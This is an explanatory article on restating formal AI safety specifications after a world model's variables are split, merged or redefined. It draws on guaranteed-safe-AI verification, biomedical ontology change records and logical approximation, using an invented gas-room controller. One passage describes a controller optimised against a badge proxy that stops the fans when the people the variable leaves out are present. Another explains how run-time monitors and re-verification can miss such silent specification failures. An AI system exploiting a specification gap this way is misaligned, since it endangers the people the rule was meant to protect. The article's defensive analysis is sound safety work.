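# Re-expressing a formal safety specification after the world model's variables are split, merged or redefined

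## What goes wrong in a safety specification when the model's variables change

A formal safety specification states mathematically which behaviours or outcomes of a system are acceptable. Engineers write it in the variables of a world model, a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings behave. When the model changes, one variable may become several (a split), several may become one (a merge), or a variable may keep its name but cover different cases (a redefinition). Someone then has to re-express the specification in the new model's variables, categories and relations, and check whether the new version still forbids what the old one was meant to forbid. Database engineers, software modellers, logicians and people who maintain medical classifications have all faced versions of this task. It is newer in AI safety, where it matters because one prominent proposal bases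 its assurances about an AI system on proofs about a model.

### A guarantee relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for an approach that uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI affects the outside world, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Ideally the certificate is a formal proof, but if nobody can find one, it may have to be an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

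The formal definition in the paper's appendix fixes a set *S* of world states, along with sets of actions and observations. A policy *π* chooses actions based on past observations and actions. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification *ψ* takes a policy and a model and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. Every model in the definition uses the same *S*. If an engineer replaces *S* with a different set of states, for example to represent two gases where there used to be one, the new model is therefore outside the domain of *ψ*, and the definition gives no rule for deriving a new specification from *ψ*.

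Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model describe the world finely enough to express the specification. They also allow for a model that is sometimes wrong. If it errs with probability at most *ε* per step, a policy with a proof of safety over *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which is about 90% when *ε* is 0.001 and *n* is 100. This bound accounts for wrong predictions but not for a specification whose terms now refer to something else, because every prediction may still be right in that case.

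### What an atomic predicate refers to

A specification's atomic predicates are its smallest true-or-false statements. Lecture notes from the University of Bremen give *x* < *y* as an example; "*x* < *y* and *a*" is not atomic because it joins two statements. In the notes' version of a model, a labelling function assigns each state the set of atomic predicates true in it. A checker needs only these labels and the transitions between states to evaluate a formula.

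The labels tie the formula to the model, but logic cannot tie the model to the world. For that, Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, used designations, each of which pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising what it denotes. His example pairs Mother(*x*, *y*) with "*x* is the genetic mother of *y*". Without "genetic", the reader cannot tell whether stepmothers count. He conceded that even the careful wording might fail if genetic engineering one day combined the inheritance of several mothers in one child, which would be a split. He asked only that a recognition rule be good enough for the world during the system's operational lifetime.

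The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, following a paper by Zave and Jackson, describes a designation as an informal description of what an atomic term means, and a definition as a formal description in other terms. When the model changes, software can expand a defined term into the terms used to define it, but somebody has to look at the world to see what a designated term refers to. Some everyday words make poor designations from the start. Jackson considered "flight" in a system for managing airline services and asked whether a cancelled flight is a flight, whether one flight can become two legs flown by different planes, and whether two can combine into one. He advised designating planes, take-offs and landings, which people can recognise reliably, and defining a "trip" from those.

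A term that refers to the wrong thing can be dangerous. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open, because the indicator registered whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson counts this as a contributing cause of the accident, and thinks the lack of an explicit designation for "valve shut" made the mistake easy.

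### A storage room and three changes

An invented example will do for most of what follows. A storage room holds cylinders of toxic gas, and an automatic controller runs the fans. The world model has a variable `occupied`, which is true when a detector registers motion, and a variable `gas`, the reading of a wall sensor in parts per million. The specification is that whenever the room is occupied, gas is at most 50 ppm:

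`always (occupied → gas ≤ 50)`

Its atomic predicates are `occupied` and `gas ≤ 50`.

Suppose chemists discover that the sensor has been responding to two different gases, and that its reading is the sum of their concentrations. The new model splits `gas` into `gas_A` and `gas_B`. Requiring `gas_A + gas_B ≤ 50` gives the same verdict as the old rule in every state. An engineer who instead limits each gas to 50 ppm would allow a state with 40 ppm of each, which the old rule forbade because the sensor read 80.

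As an example of a merge, suppose the old model of a larger room had separate readings for a north and a south zone, and the rule required both to stay at or below 50 ppm while anyone was inside. To keep the model small, its maintainers replace the two readings with their average. If the north zone is at 80 ppm and the south zone is at 10, the average is 45, so a limit of 50 on the average allows a state that the old rule forbade. A limit below 45 would exclude that state, but it would also exclude 45 ppm in both zones, which the old rule allowed.

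The site installs badge readers and redefines `occupied` to be true when a badge is in the room. A visitor without a badge no longer counts. A worker who has collapsed and stopped moving now does, though the motion detector would have missed them, and so does a badge left on a shelf. Like most redefinitions, this one handles some cases better and others worse, which is part of why redefinitions are hard to judge.

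### Loud and silent failure

After the split, the checker stops because it cannot find the variable `gas`. It also stops after the merge on any rule that mentions the north and south readings. These failures are a nuisance, but somebody knows about them before the controller goes back into service.

The badge readers cause no such interruption, because `occupied` is still in the model and still takes the values true and false. The unchanged formula parses, its types match, and the verifier can produce a valid proof. But if an unbadged visitor is in the room at 200 ppm, the rule still holds, because its "whenever" clause is false.

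Whether a specification fails loudly or silently depends more on the variables' names than on whether they were split, merged or redefined. If the modeller had kept `gas` for gas A and added `gas_B` beside it, the split would also have failed silently, leaving gas B with no limit. Renaming `occupied` to `badge_present` would have made the redefinition fail loudly, with almost no extra effort. A loud failure can also become silent if somebody replaces `gas` with `gas_A` throughout because that clears the error message. A specification can also fail silently under the Bremen definition of a labelled model, in which an atomic statement that remains in the vocabulary but appears in no state's label counts as false everywhere. If `occupied` drops out of the labels in this way, the rule holds in every state, whatever the gas level.

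The safeguards that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for deployment do not obviously help. They suggest monitoring the world model for inaccuracy at run time, and disabling the AI or switching to a trustworthy backup if any is found. They also suggest limited deployment periods, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. But a model of badges may predict badges very well, so the monitor would detect no inaccuracy and the system would pass verification against the same text again. Optimisation could make the problem worse because, as they note, a measurable proxy for a concept such as harm may track it in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises against the proxy. A controller trained to save electricity will tend to stop the fans whenever no badge is present, so the air will be worst for the people the variable leaves out.

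Silent failures can also arise when parts of a system, or the documents about it, interpret the same concept differently. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that perception models, planners, simulators, run-time monitors and safety cases may each encode a different interpretation of operational boundaries or acceptable risk. In the storage room, the fans might go by badges while the alarm still goes by motion, and each might pass its own checks. Jackson mentions an older name, "ontological drift", for a similar process among people, in which each group in an organisation gives a shared term its own meaning.

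### What a translation might preserve

"The same rule in the new model" can mean at least three things: the same formula, a formula that allows and forbids the same old cases, or a formula that expresses what the rule's authors wanted to prevent or secure.

A translation can easily preserve one of these without the others. The badge version of the room's rule keeps the formula exactly but changes the verdict on the visitor. The rule `gas_A + gas_B ≤ 50` gives the same verdicts as the old rule despite its different formula, but whether it keeps the intended meaning depends on how poisonous each gas is. If gas B is far more poisonous than gas A, the sum rule carries over a mistake that nobody could have noticed when the model had only one number for gas. Matching the old rule's verdicts is therefore good evidence for a translation only to the extent that those verdicts were right.

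Testing for agreement is not always possible either. Old logs from the wall sensor are enough to evaluate a limit on the sum of the two gases, but not separate limits on each. Old motion logs contain no badge data, so nobody can work out what result the badge rule would have given last year unless both devices were running then.

Intended meaning is the hardest of the three to pin down, and Jackson's account of requirements helps. He separates a requirement *R*, which is a condition the customer wants to hold in the world, from a specification *S*, which in his narrower sense mentions only what the machine shares with its surroundings. Between them stand assertions *E* about the environment, and *R* has to follow from *E* and *S* together:

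*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

For the storage room, *R* might be that nobody breathes air with more than 50 ppm of gas in it. *S* is the rule about readings and detections. *E* includes the assumption that people in the room move enough to set off the detector. When badges replace motion, *S* looks the same, but *E* now has to include the assumption that everyone who enters carries a badge. If visitors don't carry badges, *R* no longer follows, even though the proof that the controller satisfies *S* is still valid. A checker takes *E* as given, so *E* is the part to re-examine after a redefinition.

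### Why models change, and where the work stands in 2026

In the storage room example, new science (the second gas) and new sensors (the badge readers) were reasons to revise the model. Another reason is to correct errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a method that estimates a learned model's prediction errors during operation and adjusts a numerical safety score to allow for them. The method addresses overconfident predictions but keeps the same variables, so it doesn't cover what to do when one disappears.

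Learning will probably cause the most revisions, and some agents even invent their own predicates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sketches an agent that rebuilds its model while working. In the paper's example, a blocked corridor invalidates part of the specification of a warehouse delivery robot. A language model refines the specification, regenerates the program that serves as the world model, and submits that program for formal verification. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment. Its loop checks the new program against the new specification but never compares the new specification with the old one, which is the comparison that would reveal a silent failure.

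*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, treats "assurance renewal" as a separate task from adaptation, because successful adaptation is not evidence that a model is still safe after the update. A new encoder, which turns observations into the model's internal state, can invalidate earlier calibration, and a revised sensor can invalidate timing bounds. The survey finds little direct evidence on automatic re-certification of world models that keep changing, and calls this a research gap.

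The guaranteed-safe programme has so far approached the problem through tools. The 2024 paper gives no procedure for restating a specification after its variables change. Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its current director, Ammann, wrote the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, which calls for a store that keeps versions of models, specifications and proofs, much as programmers do with source code. When two sets of edits conflict, the store should identify the constraint they violate, and it could accept a change only if a proof accompanies it. Ammann also calls for workflows that let teams of people and AI systems update models, specifications and guarantees as they learn more. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as proofs become easier to produce,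 so people will most need to audit those. These are aims, and the thesis gives no method for translating a specification from one vocabulary to another.

ARIA is funding some of the groundwork. According to its *Funded projects*, theory teams are responsible for defining languages for world models, specifications and certificates, with data structures suited to version control, and one active project is subtitled "A theory of specification languages". The programme has a budget of £59m and runs to the end of 2027. Its applications have meanwhile moved away from physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22m for eight projects on proving software and hardware secure, and says that a planned second call for cyber-physical applications will not go ahead. Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems as the tools mature. This order is a little unfortunate for the present problem,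 since a computer's own states already have reliable formal descriptions, as Jackson observed, while people and gases do not. A store of the kind Ammann describes should catch the deletion of `gas`, because the old rule would no longer fit the new model. But redefining `occupied` to depend on badges instead of motion would violate no constraint unless somebody had recorded what the word was supposed to mean.

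## Recording what was split, merged or redefined: biomedical and web ontologies

People who maintain large biomedical ontologies record changes of this kind every month. An ontology is a published, machine-readable catalogue of kinds of things and how they relate. SNOMED CT, which over 80 countries use to code patient records, includes diseases, procedures and organisms. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) reports over 378,000 concepts in its December 2025 edition. Clinicians and programmers write queries and alert rules in this vocabulary, so they face the same problem as in the storage room example whenever an editor splits or withdraws a concept.

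### How SNOMED CT retires a concept

Every SNOMED CT concept has a numerical identifier, which editors never reuse, and a "fully specified name", which fixes its meaning. When editors retire a concept, they mark it inactive but leave it in the catalogue. According to SNOMED International's *History Supplements*, patient records have to keep the codes that doctors originally entered, for legal reasons. The editors also choose a reason for the retirement from a fixed list and, where they can, link the concept to active successors.

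The table lists the main kinds of link, based on SNOMED International's *Changes to Components* and *Historical Association Reference Sets*. For each kind, the last column gives the most demanding use in which SNOMED International's ready-made search settings follow the link.

| Link | When editors use it | Successors | Most demanding use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as | The concept duplicates another | Exactly one | Clinical decision support |
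| Replaced by | The concept is wrong, outdated or against editorial policy, and one close successor exists | One | Research and audit |
| Partially equivalent to | The concept joined several conditions with a word such as "with" | Usually two or more, all needed together | Research and audit |
| Possibly equivalent to | The concept is ambiguous | One or more, any of which may be meant | Finding patients for manual review |
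| Possibly replaced by | The concept is outdated and has several candidates, such as an organism reclassified as two | Two or more | Finding patients for manual review |
| No link | Nobody can establish the meaning, or no suitable successor exists | None | None |

"Partially equivalent to" and "possibly equivalent to" can each link a concept to two successors, but the successors are combined differently. A concept that joined two conditions becomes "A and B", and a patient's record needs both. An ambiguous concept becomes "A or B", and you can't tell from the code alone which one was meant. Neither works for the storage room's `gas`, whose value is the sum of two new variables. For numerical variables, the record of the change needs to include a formula.

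A "replaced by" link needs caution because the successor may be more general than the outdated concept. In SNOMED International's sample data, "Care of patient with infectious disease" replaces "Special care of patient with contagious disease", and "Normal variation in position" replaces "Evans and Lloyd-Thomas syndrome". If a program made the second substitution in an alert about the syndrome, the alert would apply to people with a normal variation. The software in *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* still follows both "same as" and "replaced by" links to offer users a supposedly equivalent concept. In the paper's example, it replaces "Unfamiliar environment", classed as an environment, with a concept of the same name classed as a clinical finding.

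### One ambiguous virus

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was placed under concept 415360003 in the hierarchy of organisms. The US National Library of Medicine asked whether that was the right place, and the editors found that the parent concept had two meanings. Its fully specified name, "Severe acute respiratory syndrome-related coronavirus", denoted a species, but its preferred term, "SARS coronavirus", and several synonyms denoted the strain behind the 2002–2004 outbreak. Another synonym, "SARS", denoted the disease.

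A draft analysis, SNOMED International's *IHTSDO-1233 Fast Track* (2022), weighed three repairs. Editors could keep the concept for the species and create a new one for the strain, keep it for the strain with a changed full name and create a new one for the species, or retire it as ambiguous and create two new concepts. The draft preferred retirement, although it considered use of the old concept for the species very unlikely. Keeping the identifier for the strain would have disturbed users least, but it meant changing the concept's official meaning, which the editorial guidelines do not allow. The draft also listed what depended on the concept: 140 subtypes, plus four disorders, an exposure event and a laboratory test defined by it.

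SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT January 2023 International Edition* (2023) records that the editors retired the concept as ambiguous and created separate concepts for the strain and the species. They put SARS-CoV-2 under the species, alongside the strain. They also retired the old subtypes as outdated and marked each as "replaced by" the strain.

Suppose a hospital wrote a rule in 2021 to isolate any patient whose sample contained organism 415360003 or anything beneath it, which included SARS-CoV-2. If the old code is now replaced with the strain, the rule stops covering SARS-CoV-2; if it is replaced with the species, the rule still does. But a laboratory that used the old code for a result in 2003 almost certainly meant the strain. The rule and the data therefore need different successors, even though they used the same identifier. Under the editorial rules, an ambiguous concept should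 get a "possibly equivalent to" link to each of its useful meanings. An editor can supply little more without knowing who will use the links and for what. And if the hospital had a rule about only one of the 140 subtypes, following that subtype's "replaced by" link would widen the rule to the entire strain.

### Which links a program can follow

Software can use these links to find old records with a new query, or to restate an old query in new terms. In one SNOMED International example of the first use, a count of patients referred to any service missed 738,090 records because they carried a retired duplicate of "Referral to radiology service". A program can safely recover them through the "same as" link.

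In another example, a clinician who intends to read every record searches for breast pain using all the links. The search finds patients coded with "Unilateral mastalgia", a retired concept linked to pain of the left breast and pain of the right breast. The old code does not specify the side, but pain on either side is breast pain, so these patients match the query. Generally, a program can evaluate a query despite an ambiguous link if every possible successor gives the same answer. This requires a full list of the possible successors, which SNOMED CT does not guarantee. Editors may leave out a meaning that has little clinical use, so an ambiguous concept with a single link is not necessarily equivalent to its successor.

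Lee and colleagues tabulated the reasons editors gave for retiring concepts up to the December 2025 edition. Their figures add up to about 144,000 concepts, of which 38,888 (27%) were duplicates and 32,800 (23%) were ambiguous. A program can therefore replace roughly a quarter of the retired concepts without changing the meaning, while nearly another quarter may need a person to replace them. This division is approximate because, according to SNOMED International's *SAME_AS*, editors also attached "same as" links to a significant number of concepts that they had retired for a different reason.

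The editors withdrew 415 concepts because nobody knew what they meant. Several of these were in the January 2023 release, all describing positions of the arm, and were withdrawn after a diligent search failed to establish their meaning. In Jackson's terms, the formal term remained after its designation was lost. Something similar could happen to a variable in a world model whose author has left.

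Some users want finer grades than the links provide. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* describes a project that took retired concepts from an NHS table that grades links on a four-level scale. The table grades a link 0 if the old concept always falls under the new one, and 3 if the old concept had at least two distinct meanings. A safety engineer could use the 0 grade directly, because if the old condition always implies the new one, a prohibition on the new condition also covers everything the old prohibition did.

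Replacement concepts can themselves be retired, so the links between old and new concepts form chains. SNOMED International's *Outdated Concept* gives rules for combining the links in a chain. If A was replaced by B, and B turns out to be possibly equivalent to C or D, then A is also possibly equivalent to C or D. This rule is cautious, but it can discard information. A contributor to SNOMED International's *Working with Historical Associations* objects that the wording of B may have caused the ambiguity, in which case A may never have had it, and someone would have to re-examine A to find out.

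### Exact and inexact replacements in the Gene Ontology

The Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes and their products do, has a simpler scheme with two fields, "replaced by" and "consider". obophenotype's *Keep terms up-to-date*, a guide for users of such ontologies, says that software can safely move data to a "replaced by" term, while a "consider" term needs human attention. The OBO Foundry, a federation of biomedical ontologies, likewise reserves "replaced by" for exact replacements. SNOMED CT also has a "replaced by" link but doesn't guarantee that the replacement is exact, so a program written for the Gene Ontology could silently widen rules that use SNOMED CT terms.

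An example from the software developers INCATools gives the record of a retired term, GO:0000005, "ribosomal chaperone activity". The record keeps the old definition, lists three other terms, and gives the reason for retirement: the term referred to a class of gene products and a biological process, but was listed among the molecular functions. A program could find the three candidates, but to choose among them for a particular gene, a biologist would have to know what the original annotator had observed.

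OBO Foundry's *Stability of Term Meaning* requires a term to keep denoting the same things. Editors may correct a definition's grammar or make it clearer, but they must create a new term with a new identifier if a change would substantially alter what the term refers to. Discovering 2,000 more phosphoproteins does not require a new term, because they fit the existing definition. Defining `occupied` by badges instead of motion would require a new term, and the old rule would then fail with a visible error.

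Automated checks enforce part of this. The OBO Foundry's dashboard reports an error if a logical statement elsewhere in the ontology still uses a retired term. The Gene Ontology's build system once stopped because a retired term's replacement had itself been merged into another term. The Gene Ontology's instructions are to point the retired term to the term that remains after the merge. Neither check detects when an editor keeps a term's identifier but changes its definition too much. The OBO Foundry leaves developers to judge, case by case, what counts as a minor change.

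Before editors merge a term, Gene Ontology's *Merging Ontology Terms* asks them to check which annotations and other parts of the ontology use it. If those uses do not fit the proposed merged term, the editors should consider retiring the old term instead, or ask for a review of the annotations. OBO Academy's *Obsoleting an Existing Ontology Term* extends the search to other ontologies and says to notify the groups concerned. For a safety specification, the same search would list the affected predicates.

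OWL, the World Wide Web Consortium's language for ontologies, provides fewer ways to record these changes. An ontology's author can give each version its own identifier, name the previous version, declare the two compatible or incompatible, and mark a term as deprecated. Reasoning software draws no conclusions from these annotations. The deprecation mark alone does not record why a term was deprecated or what replaces it. KGCL's *Obsoletion* notes that OBO ontologies add their own requirements. Version identifiers are still useful because a code's meaning depends on the release that defines it. NCTS's *SNOMED CT-AU 31 July 2026 release note* (2026), from Australia's terminology service, gives the exact version string to cite when using codes from that release.

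### Changes without a retirement

A concept can also change its place in the hierarchy while its identifier stays active. In January 2023, SNOMED International stopped treating "Recurrent" as a subtype of "Chronic", on the grounds that recurrent conditions end and come back while chronic ones do not end. From then on, a query for disorders with a chronic course, including subtypes, would leave out the recurrent ones. No identifier in the query had been retired, so there was no historical link to follow. The same release moved "Exposure to communicable disease" from the events to a group of purely navigational headings, but kept its identifier, because people could not agree on the concept's definition.

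SNOMED CT records reasons for retiring concepts and descriptions but not relationships, as Lee and colleagues observe. Yet many queries depend on relationships because they name a parent concept and retrieve everything beneath it. *SNOMED CT Concept Hierarchies for Computable Clinical Phenotypes From Electronic Health Record* finds that such queries stay accurate through many updates and often benefit when editors correct the hierarchy, but that some need clinical review after a release. An engineer can find those queries by running each one on the old and new releases and comparing the results, or by testing whether the ontology's logical consequences have changed.

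### Reconstructing a change that nobody recorded

If the maintainers kept no record of changes, a tool can compare two versions and propose one. PROMPTdiff, which Natalya Noy and Mark Musen described in 2002, does this with simple matching rules. One rule pairs items that have the same type and name. Another pairs two unmatched classes if their parents match and each is its parent's only unmatched child. Each new match may allow others, so the program repeats the rules until no new matches appear.

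COnto-Diff, which Michael Hartung, Anika Groß and Erhard Rahm published in 2013, classifies the changes between two versions of an ontology. It starts from a matching between the versions and a list of additions and deletions, then combines these small changes into larger ones. It reports a merge if two old concepts match one new concept, and a split if one old concept matches two new ones.

In the storage room, a tool of this kind would detect that `gas` had been removed and that `gas_A` and `gas_B` had been added. It might correctly propose a split because the names are similar, but it could not determine that the old reading was the sum of the new ones. It would match the old `occupied` to the new `occupied` and report no change, unless the model also contained a definition that mentioned the detector. Reconstruction therefore works best on changes that would cause a visible error anyway.

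### Keeping mappings up to date

A mapping between two ontologies can go out of date when either one changes. The *Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings* (SSSOM), which Nicolas Matentzoglu and colleagues published in 2022, stores one mapping per row of a table. Each row contains the two terms and the relation between them, such as an exact, broader or narrower match. Another required column records how the match was made, for example by comparing names or by manual review. Optional columns hold the author, a confidence score and the versions of the two ontologies. If the versions are filled in, a maintainer can find the rows that predate a release.

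Even a mature mapping needs considerable upkeep. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) reports that the map from SNOMED CT to the diagnostic classification ICD-10 gained 84 concepts, lost 54 and had updates to 58 more in that release, even though the map uses a fixed 2016 version of ICD-10. Editors also retired eleven concepts for patients awaiting a procedure, because such administrative matters fall outside SNOMED CT's scope. They recorded no successors, so anyone who used those codes in a query had to find an alternative on their own.

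These counts of changes do not measure how many users' queries broke. Individual cases suggest that repairs can be slow to reach the people who need them. HL7's *FHIR 32889* is a request to correct a health-data standard that still listed codes for left and right that SNOMED CT had retired in July 2018. The person who filed it suggested taking replacements from the "possibly equivalent to" links. In a similar case, HL7's *Inactive SCT concepts in bodysite-laterality value set* records the options a working group considered, the one it favoured, and the vote of ten to none with one abstention.

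A mapping can be wrong even when no term has been retired. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) describes a catalogue of 259 software-security goals, practices and related items, linked to outside standards and laws. Each link records a strength and a short reason. In October 2026 an audit found provisional links that nobody had revisited after an earlier change to the catalogue. Farinha also checked 30 hand-curated links and 30 that software had proposed from text similarity, and judged 17% of the curated links and 63% of the automatic ones wrong. The samples are small and Farinha was checking mappings he had curated himself, so the exact rates mean little, but the difference between them is large enough to be a reason against rewriting a safety rule on text similarity alone.

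Under his rule for changing the catalogue, Farinha records rejected changes in the same way as accepted ones, a practice mostly missing from the biomedical records. One entry concerns safe output encoding, a defence against malicious content in web pages. Farinha considered renaming the existing goal on input validation, but rejected the idea because it would have put items about output under a goal about input. Instead, he created a new goal and moved 31 rows of the mapping to it.

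### A change record for the storage room

A safety specification needs most of what these catalogues record, along with a formula where variables are numerical and a list of the predicates affected. For the split of `gas` and the redefinition of `occupied`, the record might look like this:

| Field | Split of `gas` | Redefinition of `occupied` |
|---|---|---|
| Old term and its designation | `gas`: reading of the wall sensor, in ppm | `occupied`: the detector registers motion |
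| New terms | `gas_A`, `gas_B`: concentration of each gas, in ppm | `badge_present`: a badge is in the room |
| Kind of change | Split | Redefinition, under a new name |
| Relation of old to new | `gas = gas_A + gas_B` | Neither implies the other: a visitor may have no badge, and a collapsed worker does not move |
| Reason | Chemists found that the sensor responds to two gases | The site installed badge readers |
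| Affected predicates | `gas ≤ 50` | `occupied`, in the ventilation rule and in any alarm that uses it |
| Decision | Limit the sum to 50 ppm for now; ask a toxicologist about separate limits | None yet: the safety engineer has to decide how to cover visitors |
| Rejected alternatives | 50 ppm for each gas, which is laxer than the old rule | Keeping the name `occupied`, which would hide the change |

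Each entry would also need the model versions before and after the change, the date, and the names of the people who made the decision. SNOMED International's July 2026 release notes name the two people who approved them and give the dates.

Software can fill in some of this record by comparing the two models to list the old and new terms, searching the specification for the affected predicates, and testing the formula for `gas` against any period when the old and new sensors ran side by side. People who know the room have to supply the designations and the reason, preferably at the time of the change, since the editors who investigated the arm positions had only the old names to work from. The relation between `occupied` and `badge_present` is the hardest entry to complete, because it depends on listing situations in which the two differ. An engineer who thought of the visitor but not of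 the badge left on a shelf would produce a record that looked complete but missed a case.

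## Deciding whether the old predicate can still be stated

Once the change record relates the old terms to the new ones, an engineer can work out whether the new variables determine the old predicate, meaning that their values always settle whether it holds. If they do, an exact translation is possible. Otherwise the engineer has to choose between a replacement that is sometimes too strict and one that is sometimes too lax.

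### Computing the old state from the new one

After a split, a program can usually recover the old state. An interpretation map is a function *q* that gives, for each state of the new model, the old state it corresponds to. For the storage room with two gases,

*q*(`gas_A`, `gas_B`) = `gas_A + gas_B`

Any old predicate *P* then becomes "*P* holds of *q*(state)". For `gas ≤ 50`, this gives the limit on the sum that is already in the change record. The translation is exact because it is true in a new state if and only if *P* was true in the corresponding old state. Software can translate predicates this way by substitution, and migration functors extend the idea to whole database schemas.

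The map does not have to be reversible. Concentrations of (10, 40) and (25, 25) both correspond to an old reading of 50, so the old predicate gave the same result for both. The map must still match how the sensor responded to each gas. If the sensor had responded twice as strongly to gas B, the old reading would have been `gas_A + 2 × gas_B`. A room with 40 ppm of gas B alone would then have read 80 and broken the old rule, but a limit of 50 on the plain sum would allow it.

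### When several old states become one

In the larger room, where the average of the north and south readings replaced the two readings, the function instead goes from old states to new ones. Each pair of readings has one average, but many pairs can have the same average. An old predicate can still be stated exactly only if it has the same truth value in all the old states that were merged into the same new state. For example, "the two readings add up to at most 100" can be restated as "the average is at most 50".

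The predicate "both zones are at most 50 ppm" can't be stated if the new model keeps only the average of two equal zones. An average of 40 ppm fits both (40, 40), where the predicate is true, and (10, 70), where it is false. Any formula about the average has the same truth value in both states, so none can replace the old predicate.

The engineer can still approximate the old predicate, "both zones at most 50", from either side. Concentrations are never negative, so if the average is at most 25, the readings add up to at most 50 and neither zone can exceed 50. "Average at most 25" is an under-approximation, which holds only where the old predicate certainly held. A higher limit would not work, since an average of 26 could come from readings of 52 and 0. If both zones are at most 50, so is their average, which makes "average at most 50" an over-approximation that holds wherever the old predicate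 might have held. If the average is above 25 but no more than 50, the engineer cannot tell from it whether the old predicate held.

Other facts about the room can narrow this gap. If a mixing fan keeps the zones within 10 ppm of each other, the higher one is at most 5 ppm above the average, and the under-approximation loosens to "average at most 45". The safety proof then depends on the fan, so the fan belongs among the assumptions about the environment. Alternatively, the modeller could keep the higher of the two readings as an extra variable and state the old predicate exactly, as a limit of 50 on that variable.

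### When no function runs either way

With the badge readers, the old values don't determine the new ones, and the new values don't determine the old ones. The change record can therefore only give a relation, which lists the pairs of old and new values that can occur together. Both approximations can still be defined. The under-approximation holds in a new state if *P* holds in every old state that can occur with it, and the over-approximation holds if *P* holds in at least one.

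For `occupied`, all four combinations of motion and badge are possible. The under-approximation is therefore false everywhere and the over-approximation is true everywhere, so the badge variable is useless as a replacement on its own. If a turnstile admitted nobody without a badge, and only people set off the detector, motion would imply a badge and `badge_present` would be a usable over-approximation. The under-approximation would still be false everywhere, because a badge can be left on a shelf when there is no motion.

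Suppose the badge system can also report "reader offline", and the record does not relate this new state to any old state. *P* then holds in every related old state, because there are none, so the under-approximation is true by default. The over-approximation is false because there is no related old state in which *P* holds. Both errors are in the dangerous direction, so the engineer should treat a new state with no entry as compatible with every old state.

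### Which approximation is safe in which position

Take the rule "if occupied, then ventilated". It becomes stricter if its condition applies more often or if its requirement is harder to meet. To be sure of forbidding everything the old rule forbade, the engineer needs the over-approximation in the condition and the under-approximation in the requirement. With the turnstile and the averaged zones, the storage room's rule becomes

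`always (badge_present → average ≤ 25)`

Any behaviour that satisfies this rule also satisfies the old one. If the engineer had put the under-approximation of `occupied` in the condition, the condition would be false everywhere, so the rule would never apply.

Negation reverses which approximation is needed. For example, a rule might require an alarm to sound when "both zones are at most 50" is false. The alarm has to sound in every doubtful case, so the predicate inside the negation must hold only when both zones are certain to be at most 50. The rule therefore uses the under-approximation, and the alarm sounds whenever the average is above 25.

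For longer formulas, counting negations determines which approximation to use, following a definition in *Interpolation and Query Rewriting* (Benedikt, 2026). The formula is first rewritten with only "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers, so that "if A then B" becomes "not A, or B". A predicate occurs positively if it is inside an even number of negations, and negatively if the number is odd. Positive occurrences take the under-approximation and negative ones the over-approximation.

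Some predicates occur both positively and negatively in a rule. Suppose the old rule was that the alarm sounds exactly when a zone exceeds 50 ppm. The strict translation requires the alarm at any average above 25, to avoid missing a dangerous zone, and forbids it at any average up to 50, to avoid a false alarm. No controller can satisfy both demands at an average of 40, so somebody has to decide which error is worse and relax the demand that prevents the other. In other rules, the predicate occurs both ways only because of how the rule is worded. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) derives a theorem of Lyndon's that covers these rules: if making a predicate true in more cases can never turn the rule from true to false, then some equivalent formula contains the predicate only positively.

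Approximating the largest possible piece of a rule at once also helps. Suppose the old rule required at least one zone to be at most 50 ppm, so that people had somewhere to go. The under-approximation of "north is at most 50" is "average at most 25", and the same is true for south, so joining the two with "or" still gives a limit of 25. But the lower reading can never exceed the average, so the whole rule is certain to hold whenever the average is at most 50. Translating each predicate separately would halve the limit unnecessarily.

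### The price of a sound translation

The strict rule forbids some behaviour that was safe. A room with 40 ppm in each zone satisfied the old rule but violates this one. On a graph, the pairs of readings that the old rule allowed fill a square, and "average at most 25" allows only a triangle with half its area. The forbidden half includes states in which moderate levels of gas are spread evenly, as one would hope to see in a well-mixed room. Without the turnstile, the controller would have to keep the air within the limit even when nobody was there.

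A strict translation can be dangerous. If an old rule locked the doors whenever a zone exceeded 50 ppm, its strict translation would lock them at 30 ppm in each zone, which might keep a colleague from reaching someone who had collapsed. An approximation is conservative only with respect to the rule it translates, so the engineer has to check it against the other rules too.

A theorem in Alglave and Cousot's *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) shows that this loss is unavoidable. They study guards that accept or reject an AI agent's proposed actions using only the outputs of certain services. Given a set of possible worlds, their guard accepts an output only if the action would be acceptable in every world that produces it. They prove that this guard is sound, meaning it never accepts an unacceptable action in any of those worlds, and that no other sound guard accepts an output that this one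 rejects. A guard can decide every case correctly if and only if worlds with the same output never require opposite decisions. In terms of re-expressing a specification, the worlds are old states, the outputs are new variables, and the guard is the under-approximation. The condition for deciding every case correctly is then the test for whether the old predicate survives a merge.

In the running example, an agent is helping a woman called Oma renew her passport. She edits the draft just before the agent marks it as ready, and nothing records the edit. The readiness service returns the same output whether or not she made the edit, so a guard that relies on it alone must either accept both cases or reject both. Adding a service that detects edits would let the guard tell the cases apart, which further analysis of the existing record cannot do.

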